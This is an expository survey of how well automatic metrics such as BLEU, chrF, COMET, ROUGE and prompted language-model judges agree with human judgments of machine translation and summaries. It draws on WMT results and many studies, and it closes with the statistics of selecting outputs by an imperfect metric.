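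Callison-Burch and colleagues found two cases in which BLEU ranked a good system far too low. The first came from a 2005 evaluation by NIST, a US standards agency, of seven Arabic–English entries. The entry that people ranked first came sixth under BLEU. Across all seven entries, BLEU scores accounted for 14% of the variance in human adequacy scores (R² = 0.14), and 87% when that entry was excluded. For fluency, the figures were 0.2% and 74%.

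People who spoke only English had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. In one example, the reference translation said that Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. The system with the second-highest BLEU score omitted the boycott, but its output shared 27 single words and 10 four-word sequences with the references. The edited entry said that Kharazi would "not attend" and had similar counts, 24 and 12. The raters gave the system's translation 2 and 3 out of 5 for adequacy and the edited one 4 and 5.

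The edited entry wasn't really a machine translation system, so Callison-Burch and colleagues used only fully automatic systems in their second comparison. One was Systran, a commercial system that translated French into English with rules written by linguists. The other was a statistical system trained on 1/64 of the available data, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences and put Systran clearly ahead on both adequacy and fluency. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for following changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but advised against using it to compare systems built on different principles.

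The opposite failure, a high BLEU score for translations that people dislike, turned up at a workshop on Asian languages. Tan, Dehdari and van Genabith (2015), in *An Awkward Disparity between BLEU / RIBES Scores and Human Judgements in Machine Translation*, describe their own system for translating Korean patents into Japanese. It scored 85.23 BLEU, 16 points above the organizers' baseline. Five crowd workers compared each translation with the baseline's and voted, and the organizers calculated

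human score = 100 × (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

The system scored −17.75. Tan and colleagues also submitted a copy of the baseline as a check, and it scored +3.50, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the system's loss. The loss was modest, though. If there had been no ties, a score of −17.75 would mean the system won 41% of the comparisons.

Two sentences help explain it. In the first, the system and the baseline differed mainly in how they wrote the Japanese word for "respectively". The system used the spelling found in patents, which matched the reference, and scored 64 BLEU against the baseline's 43, but the workers preferred the baseline's everyday spelling. In the second, the system swapped two technical values and gave a melting point of 72°C instead of 89.9°C. All five workers preferred the baseline's correct version, but it scored only 5.5 points higher on BLEU,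 and it scored lower than the wrong version on RIBES, a metric that emphasizes word order. Only the second sentence is clearly a failure of the metrics, since a patent lawyer might well have preferred the system's spelling in the first.

Individual cases can't show how often BLEU fails. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) borrowed a method from medicine. A drug trial may measure the level of a virus in patients' blood instead of how long they live, but only if studies have shown that the first predicts the second. Reiter searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 34 that reported a total of 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation. Following a German medical institute's criteria, he counted correlations of 0.85 or more as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium.

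Most correlations between BLEU and human judgments were medium or high for whole translation systems, but correlations were poor for single translations and for systems that generate text from data rather than translate. Reiter concluded that BLEU was suitable for diagnosing problems while developing a translation system, but not as the main evidence in a scientific paper.

The results were also unstable. At WMT, the correlation for German–English news translation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English–German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Some of this variation may be noise, because the correlations were calculated over small groups of systems, but developers still have little assurance that BLEU will work on next year's systems. Reiter also found that only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and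 those correlations were all low or negative. None of the papers measured the effect on real users.

In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft published a much larger comparison, *To Ship or Not to Ship*. They used 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 systems to test how often metrics identified the better of two systems. COMET was more accurate than BLEU, and they argued that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad decisions about which to release. By then, the case for replacing string matching with trained metrics looked strong.

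### WMT25: string matching recovers

The WMT25 results were surprising. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic scorers and published averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figures below are soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level figures are pairwise accuracy with ties, calculated within each source text.

| Metric | Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
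| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |
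| Source-only sentinel | Never receives the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| UvA-MT | Likelihood | 0.466 | 0.464 |

Prompted judges were the best at ranking systems, and trained metrics did worse than BLEU. On single translations, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places, but the margins were small. YiSi-1 ordered about two more pairs per hundred correctly than COMET-22, which is little reason to prefer it for choosing among candidate translations. The trained metrics had led in earlier years, and their loss of that lead needs explaining.

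UvA-MT uses a likelihood as its score. Its developers adjusted Gemma 3, without using any human ratings, so that the average probability per token of a translation would reflect its quality. Even after this adjustment, the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which systems people preferred, doing no better at the system level than the source-only sentinel. They were more useful on single translations, at 0.464, but still well below a simple count of shared characters. These results come from one entry, which isn't enough to decide whether likelihood could work as a metric.

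Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the unusual ranking. The organizers had chosen difficult source texts, the segments were paragraphs instead of sentences, and each language pair had fewer segments. The campaign also covered more languages, with a wider range of translation quality. These are conjectures, and Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis.

They tested two other explanations. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy changed most scores by less than 0.01, so the choice of system-level statistic does not explain the result. Removing translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics had a larger effect. It raised COMET-22 from 0.709 to 0.770 but barely changed chrF, reducing chrF's lead from 0.080 to 0.016. Most of chrF's advantage over COMET-22 in ranking systems therefore seems to come from the tuned systems.

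Two features of the test may also have affected the segment-level ranking, though the size of either effect is unknown. People rated only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF. This selection may have favored metrics based on surface differences. The measure used for the ranking can also disadvantage judges that give whole-number scores, as earlier tests of GEMBA-MQM showed, so Claude 4's 0.352 may understate its ability to assess a translation.

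Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large a difference in metric score has to be before human raters are likely to find a significant difference too. For every pair of systems, they checked whether the human scores differed significantly, then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each difference in metric score. For BLEU, a lead of 3.0 points corresponded to 80% confidence that raters would also find a significant difference. The same threshold was 2.8 for chrF, 6.1 for GPT-4.1, and 0.017 for COMET-22, which uses a scale from 0 to 1.

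A much smaller lead is enough to be statistically significant in the metric itself. For BLEU, a lead of 0.87 points gave 80% confidence that the difference was significant. A developer whose new system gains 1.5 BLEU can therefore be fairly sure that its output is closer to the references, but doesn't have good evidence that anyone would notice an improvement. The thresholds pool 14 language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

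### The quality of the reference

The quality of a reference-based metric is limited by its references. Translators often stay close to the wording of the source, and a literal reference favors systems that translate literally. In *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (2020), Markus Freitag, David Grangier and Isaac Caswell tested a remedy. They asked linguists to paraphrase existing English–German references, then scored systems against the paraphrases. The correlation with human judgments rose for every metric they tried, including ones based on embeddings. Giving BLEU several references did not raise its correlation for high-quality systems, which are the ones developers most need to compare. The usual defense of BLEU, that enough references remove its faults, therefore doesn't hold for those systems.

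References at WMT25 varied greatly in quality. In the human evaluation, the reference was alone in the top group for five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic. It ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 for English–Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech–German. In those three pairs, a system could lose points on reference-based metrics for translating better than the reference.

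Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level agreement in the two groups. With the poor references, agreement fell by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. It fell by 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which received no reference, and rose by 0.16 to 0.20 for several smaller language models that also worked without references.

The improvement can't be due to the references, because those models never received them. It is more probably due to the different languages in the groups. Small models know much more Russian, Chinese and German than Estonian or Icelandic, so they should be better judges in the group that happens to have poor references. The language difference also makes the string metrics' results harder to interpret, but they fell so much further than the other metrics that poor references are still the most plausible explanation for their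 decline.

Switching to reference-free metrics would not solve the problem everywhere. COMETKiwi, the reference-free relative of COMET-22, scored 0.526 at the system level, compared with 0.709 for COMET-22. A good reference contains information about the correct translation that a weak scorer can't infer from the source. The strongest language models seem to depend less on references, since GPT-4.1 without a reference and TASER-Ref were nearly tied at the system level.

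### Translations into the wrong language

Some systems at WMT25 produced fluent text in the wrong variety or script. They often wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, and they mixed languages when asked for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. Some wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. The automatic scores used to choose which systems people would rate had not revealed these problems.

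Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could detect catastrophic translations, meaning those that raters scored below 10 out of 100. For each scorer, they chose the cutoff that worked best on the test data, which favors the scorer, and calculated F1. F1 combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged. They also treated a second human rater as a scorer.

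| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% | 8% |

In Arabic, a sentinel that flags every translation as catastrophic had an F1 of 76%, which implies that about 61% of the translations were catastrophic. Claude 4 and GEMBA-v2 did barely better, so the Arabic results are weaker than they look. In Serbian, where catastrophic translations were rare, the best language models were useful, but most other metrics missed or misidentified the majority of them.

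The human advantage was specific to these languages. For English–Icelandic, the second rater reached 46% and GPT-4.1 reached 54%, and for English–Russian both were below 20%. People agree that text in the wrong script is useless, but they don't agree well about which ordinary bad translations deserve less than 10 points. A developer can catch wrong-script text more easily with a separate check for language and script than with a better quality metric.

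### WMT26: prompted judges lead at both levels

A year later, prompted judges had also taken the lead on single translations. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces results from the WMT26 findings for eight priority language pairs.

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.924 | 0.736 |
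| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted (gemba-poly) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The segment-level figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. WMT26 replaced accuracy with pairwise difference Pearson, which doesn't disadvantage whole-number scores in the same way. Raters also saw three translations of each text at once, which probably makes their scores for competing translations more consistent. Some of the judges' progress may come from these changes and some from better models. The choice of model clearly matters, because the older Llama 3.3 scored below chrF on both measures.

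The references were now edited or automatically selected machine translations. An edited translation keeps much of its original wording, so string metrics may favor the system that produced the first draft. Even so, chrF scored 0.890 at ranking systems, behind only the strong AI-based scorers and ahead of COMET-22. That is a good result for a metric that counts shared characters and needs very little compute, and it supports using chrF to monitor systems when an expensive judge isn't practical.

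Tencent's scorer, TransRubric, also prompts a language model, which lists errors by type and severity before giving a score from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, TransRubric's agreement with people was 0.744 on single translations and 0.920 on systems. A simpler prompt to the same model produced 0.736 and 0.924, so the detailed list of errors added little to the agreement, though it may still help developers see what went wrong.

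Zheng and colleagues also compared TransRubric with ten annotators who had studied English at university, using 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts revised the annotators' scores to create a standard. TransRubric agreed with this standard on 59.9% of pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7% and seven of them did worse than TransRubric. The comparison somewhat favors the annotators, because the standard includes their own scores, so the result is reasonable evidence that TransRubric is at least as good as a typical annotator of this kind. It doesn't show that either is very good, because guessing would be right about half the time.

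They also report that scores for one translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs of TransRubric and 15.6 across the ten people. This comparison is less informative, because ten runs of one scorer share all its biases and should resemble ten ratings by the same person more than ratings by ten different people.

The report's rankings may reflect one such bias. TransRubric used two judges for these rankings, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the translation system with the highest average score was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode. The same system came fourth under GEMBA, which was run with a different company's model. Judges that favor their own output would produce this pattern, but so would metrics that differ on quality for other reasons, and there are no human ratings of these translations to show which explanation is right.

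### Languages with little data

The averages for WMT25 and WMT26 can obscure weak results for individual languages. Developers most need metrics for languages with few translators, but these languages also have few reference translations and few human ratings for metrics to learn from. WMT26 added Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia, and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Only English–Northern Sámi was among the eight priority pairs, so the averages above exclude Ladin and Ligurian.

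The Tencent report contains some indirect evidence of how uncertain scores become for less widely used languages. It gives TransRubric and GEMBA scores for translations between Mandarin and five languages or varieties: Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian in its traditional script, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese. TransRubric put Claude Opus 5.5 almost seven points ahead of Tencent's largest model (90.6 to 83.9), while GEMBA gave both 70.2. For translation between Chinese and 32 more widely used languages, the leads measured by the two methods differed by less than two points.

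A metric that ranks systems well within each language can still mislead when developers average its scores across languages. Suppose a serious error lowers the score by ten points in one language and by two in another. A system that makes the error in the first language will have a lower average than one that makes it in the second, although people would consider them equally good. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests for this bias with artificial translations of controlled, equal quality across languages. In experiments with nine metrics, translations of equal quality received different scores in different languages, and averages across languages were inconsistent with human judgment. The paper proposes rescaling each language's scores so that their distributions match. This requires test data of known quality in every language, which is hardest to obtain for the languages where the bias is likely to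 matter most.

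## Metrics in summarization

In 2004 Chin-Yew Lin adapted the idea behind BLEU to create ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour et al., 2020) re-examined ROUGE when it was still the standard metric in most summarization papers. ROUGE's record resembles BLEU's, except for a worse failure in 2022, when it gave the lowest scores to the system whose summaries people liked best.

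### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary and a reference share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. Lin emphasized recall, which suited evaluations that capped the length of summaries. Without a cap, a system could get high recall by copying the whole article, so papers now usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

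Suppose the reference is "The minister did not know about the payments before the election". Here are the F1 scores of three possible summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister did know about the payments before the election | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Before the election the minister did not know about the payments | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| The minister only learned of the payments after the vote | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

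The first summary accuses the minister of something the reference denies, but it still gets almost full marks because only one word is missing. The second has the right meaning but loses more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L score because a phrase has moved. The third is also accurate, but it scores at most half as much as the false summary on every version of ROUGE. ROUGE also doesn't compare summaries with the article, so a summary would gain points by repeating a mistake in the reference.

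### Why summaries are harder to score than translations

Unlike a translator, who has to convey everything in the source, a summarizer chooses what to leave out. Two good summaries of a council meeting might therefore share no facts if one covers the budget and the other a resignation.

Even careful human scoring can depend on what the reference's writer chose to include. Bhandari and colleagues split each reference into short facts and asked crowd workers which of them a reader could infer from a system's summary. One reference, about a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto, yielded 13 facts. A summary by the model BART conveyed seven, including the winner and the score, and omitted the other six, which included the manager's name and a detail about a megaphone. The summary also mentioned that the players stayed on the pitch to celebrate with supporters, but it received no credit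 for this because the fact wasn't on the list.

Raters commonly score several aspects of a summary's quality: relevance (whether it contains the important points), coherence (whether its sentences fit together), fluency, and faithfulness (whether the article supports the summary's claims), which some papers call consistency. A summary made of sentences copied from different parts of an article may be completely faithful but barely coherent.

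People weigh these qualities differently. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), six raters compared the same 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a language model and one by a freelance writer. Their agreement was 0.32 on which summary contained more facts and 0.07 on which was better overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters had stable preferences, so the group average described few of them well.

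*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) puts correlations with human judgment at about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics in summarization and above 0.9 for trained metrics in translation between widely used languages. Part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of metric.

### The evidence up to 2021

Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations sponsored by the US government. Human assessors had judged how much of a reference's content each summary covered. ROUGE scores agreed well with these judgments for summaries of single articles and less well for summaries that combined several. Using more than one reference raised the agreement. Because the assessors judged coverage, these results support ROUGE as a measure of content, but not of truth or readability.

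DUC's successor, TAC, produced the human ratings that researchers used to test metrics for the following decade. Bhandari and colleagues checked whether conclusions from the 2008 and 2009 TAC data still held. They collected the output of 25 recent systems on 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories that uses the bullet-point highlights published with each story as its reference summary. Eleven systems were extractive (they copied sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they wrote new ones). Four crowd workers checked each summary against the list of facts from the reference.

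Most of the old conclusions did not hold on the new data. MoverScore, which compares word embeddings, and JS-2, which compares how often word pairs occur, were the best metrics on the TAC data, but here their correlations with human scores for extractive systems were only about 0.1. ROUGE-2 was significantly better than every other metric for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together. This is weaker evidence for ROUGE-2 than it seems, because the human score was the share of the reference's facts that a summary contained, and a metric that counts the reference's word pairs has a natural advantage at predicting that score.

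The new data also contradicted the usual pattern that metrics rank systems better than they score single outputs. For extractive systems, MoverScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.05 at the system level and 0.74 for summaries of the same article. A likely reason is that these systems all copy sentences from the same articles, so their average quality differs little. When Bhandari and colleagues narrowed the set from all 25 systems to the best few, correlation with human judgments fell for every metric, in some cases below zero. They didn't test these results for significance because so few systems remained.

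*SummEval* (Fabbri and Kryściński, 2020) released what became the standard test data for summarization metrics. It compared 14 metrics on the output of 23 models. The human-rated part contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Unlike a single overall rating, these separate scores can show that a metric agrees well with human judgments of one quality and poorly with judgments of another.

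Sixteen systems are too few to measure a system-level correlation precisely. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) estimated the uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the rated data and recalculating the correlation for each. The confidence intervals were wide, and many newer metrics showed no significant improvement over ROUGE. In some settings, BERTScore and QAEval, which tests whether a summary answers questions drawn from the reference, did show a significant improvement. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also reports wide intervals, which narrowed as the number of rated summaries grew.

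### Faithfulness to the source

Abstractive systems can state things that the article doesn't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides these hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information from the article, for instance by attributing one person's job to another. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader couldn't infer from the article. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries in the study contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also false.

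ROUGE and BERTScore tracked faithfulness less closely than entailment-based scores did. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, so it can compare the summary directly with the article. A word-overlap metric doesn't make this comparison, so an invented date lowers a summary's precision by a word or two, the same as a harmless synonym.

The reference summaries in XSum, a popular dataset of BBC articles, encouraged models to invent details. Goyal, Li and Durrett explain in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) that the dataset's creators removed each article's first sentence and used it as the reference. That sentence often contains a name or a number that appears nowhere else in the text. A model trained on such pairs learns to supply details missing from the article, and its ROUGE score rises whenever those details match the reference.

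Zhang and colleagues asked raters whether XSum references and model-written summaries were faithful to the article. The raters judged only 37% of the references faithful, compared with 57% of the summaries by Pegasus, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on XSum's articles and references. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions reached 97% with no examples in its prompt, but 77% with five XSum references as examples. Since the model was the same and only the examples changed, this drop is strong evidence that the XSum references made its summaries less faithful.

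### People preferred GPT-3, and the metrics did not

Goyal and colleagues compared that instruction-trained GPT-3 with two systems that had learned from standard summarization datasets. BRIO was the best fine-tuned summarizer of the time. T0 was a general model whose training tasks included several of those datasets. They used 100 CNN and 100 BBC stories published between March and June 2022, to make sure no model had already seen them. They asked for three-sentence summaries of the CNN stories and one-sentence summaries of the BBC ones.

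Three crowd workers read the competing summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave the workers no definition of quality and asked what they would like to see while browsing the web. The human figures below are majority votes. Separately, the researchers ran automatic metrics on 500 articles from the test set of each standard dataset.

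| Articles | System | Voted best | Voted worst | ROUGE-L on the matching dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 |
| CNN | T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BBC | T0 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |

On the BBC stories in XSum, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in exactly the reverse of the human order. BRIO led GPT-3 by about 7 ROUGE points on CNN and 20 on XSum, but people preferred GPT-3 on both. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they generally believed that a lead of five points or more reflected a real preference. GPT-3 scored even lower than the scores earlier papers reported for copying an article's first three sentences. BLEU, BERTScore and QAEval also ranked BRIO above GPT-3 on both datasets.

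The human result has some weaknesses. GPT-3 wrote longer summaries, averaging about 68 words on CNN compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, and readers may have preferred the extra information. The three workers unanimously chose GPT-3 as the best for fewer than 30% of articles. BRIO's poor results on BBC stories also partly reflect its training data, since the version used there produced obvious failures on around 30% of articles. Goyal and colleagues repaired or replaced these by hand. But these weaknesses don't come close to explaining why the metrics reversed the order, and GPT-3's lead was statistically significant on both sets of articles.

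T0 had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on CNN, DailyMail and XSum, but GPT-3 scored higher on Newsroom, the only one of the four datasets that T0 had not trained on. Learning how a dataset's references are usually written evidently raised a model's scores by several points, whether or not readers liked that style.

Metrics that need no reference also failed. Goyal and colleagues tried seven, including five that check a summary's facts against the article, and none matched the human ranking on both kinds of story. Most of the fact-checking metrics gave GPT-3 low scores on CNN, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries. Some of these metrics had been trained with standard references as examples of correct summaries. Others had been developed and tested only on the output of fine-tuned systems, not on text like GPT-3's.

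### How much of the failure came from the references

A low ROUGE score for a good summary can be the fault of the metric or of the reference. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had crowd workers rate summaries by ten language models, two fine-tuned systems and the datasets' own references. Most of the systems scored higher than the references on every quality. They then calculated Kendall's tau between system-level metric scores and human ratings:

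| Metric and dataset | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore, XSum | −0.23 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The metrics did best on qualities that the references had. XSum's references are reasonably coherent but usually unfaithful, and systems whose summaries resembled them tended to be coherent and unfaithful too. BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-L, so comparing meanings instead of words didn't help when the reference was unfaithful.

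Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles. Raters found 93% of the new summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references. With the freelancers' summaries as references, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. Better references therefore fix part of the problem, but they are expensive and slow to produce, at $4 and 12 to 15 minutes per article, which is why the large datasets had relied on text that news sites had already published.

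Part of the problem also seems to come from comparing different kinds of systems. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 with human ratings of relevance, yet fine-tuned systems scored higher on it than language models that people rated equally well or better. Among the language models, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 5 points usually corresponded to better human ratings. These results fit the advice Callison-Burch and colleagues gave about BLEU in 2006, to compare only systems of similar design, although the fairly high overall correlation did not show that this restriction was needed.

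Word overlap still has some narrow uses. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that ROUGE and BLEU correlate weakly or negatively with human judgments on most datasets it covers, but that ROUGE-1 correlates substantially with them on patents. In a patent, replacing a technical term with a near-synonym may be an error, so a metric that penalizes different wording is closer to what readers want.

### AI judges on summaries

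In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) found that researchers still tested summarization metrics mainly on news datasets, and called for more varied ones. Newer studies, mostly of language models prompted to act as judges, cover a wider range of texts.

AI judges are good at ranking systems. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), people and an AI judge evaluated ten ways of turning German court decisions into press releases, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. Seventeen models summarized product and restaurant reviews written in several languages, and people rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for faithfulness, coverage, coherence and naturalness. The best judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, agreed with people on 91%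 of system pairs. Judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters agreed with people on 71% to 80%.

For single summaries, no judge exceeded 51% accuracy, though guessing would score below 50% because ties count as a third outcome. GPT-4.1 gave almost all the output from between four and nine of the models perfect scores on every criterion, which made it useless for choosing between their summaries. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' good system rankings may come from superficial properties of the text. The range in quality between systems probably helped too, since average human ratings ran from 3.5 for the weakest model to 6.1 for the strongest. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) also reports that some judges give summaries similar scores, and proposes checking instead whether the summary keeps particular facts, names and answers from the source.

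AI judges do better on single outputs when the question is narrow. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three students and an AI judge scored how well summaries covered 240 items from videos. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the students' average, and correlations between pairs of students ranged from 0.72 to 0.78. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because the average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's scores.

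Agreement between AI judges and people also depends on which aspect of a summary they are rating. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate the SummEval summaries. For overall quality, the seven largest judges had a correlation of 0.69 with the three experts. Cong and colleagues then predicted each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect being rated, and compared each rating's distance from its prediction with the median distance for that group, either people or AI judges. For consistency, 75% of the AI judges' ratings were further from the prediction than their group's median, compared with 51% of people's ratings. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people. A large deviation isn't necessarily a mistake, since a fluent summary with one false claim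 should get a consistency score well below its overall quality. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently.

In the most recent large comparison, people preferred human-written references to model summaries, reversing earlier human judgments. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on five datasets that include very long documents, science news and European law. Crowd workers ranked the reference above each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They rated the references higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated GPT-5.4 and Claude higher for coherence. When the five models judged one another's summaries against the references, they preferred the references in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

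Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favored models because raters gave a single overall preference, which rewards fluency. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own win rates also come from overall rankings. The references are a more likely cause, since bullet points from a news site often aren't real summaries, unlike a journalist's account of a scientific paper.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports over 94,000 choices by AI judges between human and machine summaries. For all but one judge, the preference for the machine summary grew as the two summaries overlapped less. The paper interprets this pattern as bias, but part of the preference may be correct. Some of the human summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, and people also rate that dataset's reference summaries below good machine summaries.

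### Checking faithfulness automatically

Developers have also trained specialized models to detect unsupported claims. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a checker with 8 billion parameters on examples that larger models generated and filtered. Across 12 tasks, it outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3, two much more expensive general-purpose models from OpenAI. A general-purpose model of similar size can be far weaker. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 matched human faithfulness labels with a balanced accuracy of 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to only 61%, and results varied greatly between datasets.

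Whether a checker counts a claim as an error depends on what it compares the summary with. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, human references for science news scored below the average of the five models. When they also checked against outside knowledge, the references scored higher, because the writers had added true background that was absent from the source. The source-only check would suit a hospital summarizing a patient's notes but not a newspaper explaining a discovery.

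Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a test on 522 customer-support cases in which an expert auditor decided the correct answers. A GPT-4o judge matched the auditor more closely than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure, even though each human label was the majority vote of three annotators.

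One reason may be that people judge a summary as a whole. If one sentence in five is invented, the average faithfulness of the sentences is 80%, but the summary still contains a falsehood. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five AI judges had flagged at least one sentence. A closer reading of up to 25 such summaries per dataset suggested that the judges were right more often than the raw disagreement implied. When annotators' labels are the standard, a checker is marked wrong for catching errors the annotators overlooked, so developers need labels for individual sentences to tell which checkers are better.

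## What happens when a system is trained on the metric

The agreement figures in the previous sections come mostly from systems that were not trained to raise the metric. Selecting or training with a metric favors the outputs that score highest on it, and the metric agrees less well with human judgments of those outputs. Part of this drop in agreement is a statistical effect that occurs with any imperfect measure, and the rest depends on whether the metric has flaws that optimization can exploit.

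### Regression to the mean

Suppose a system writes many translations of one sentence. Express the metric score and the true quality of each translation in standard deviations above the average. If the two have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then a translation with metric score m has an expected quality of

E(quality | m) = ρm

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between metric and quality is 0.5, picking the highest-scoring of 16 translations therefore raises the metric score by 1.77 standard deviations but quality by only 0.88. The other half of the apparent gain is metric error that happened to favor the chosen translation.

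The metric's scores also correlate less with quality among the selected translations than among the original ones. If a developer repeats the selection for thousands of sentences, range restriction lowers the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.3.

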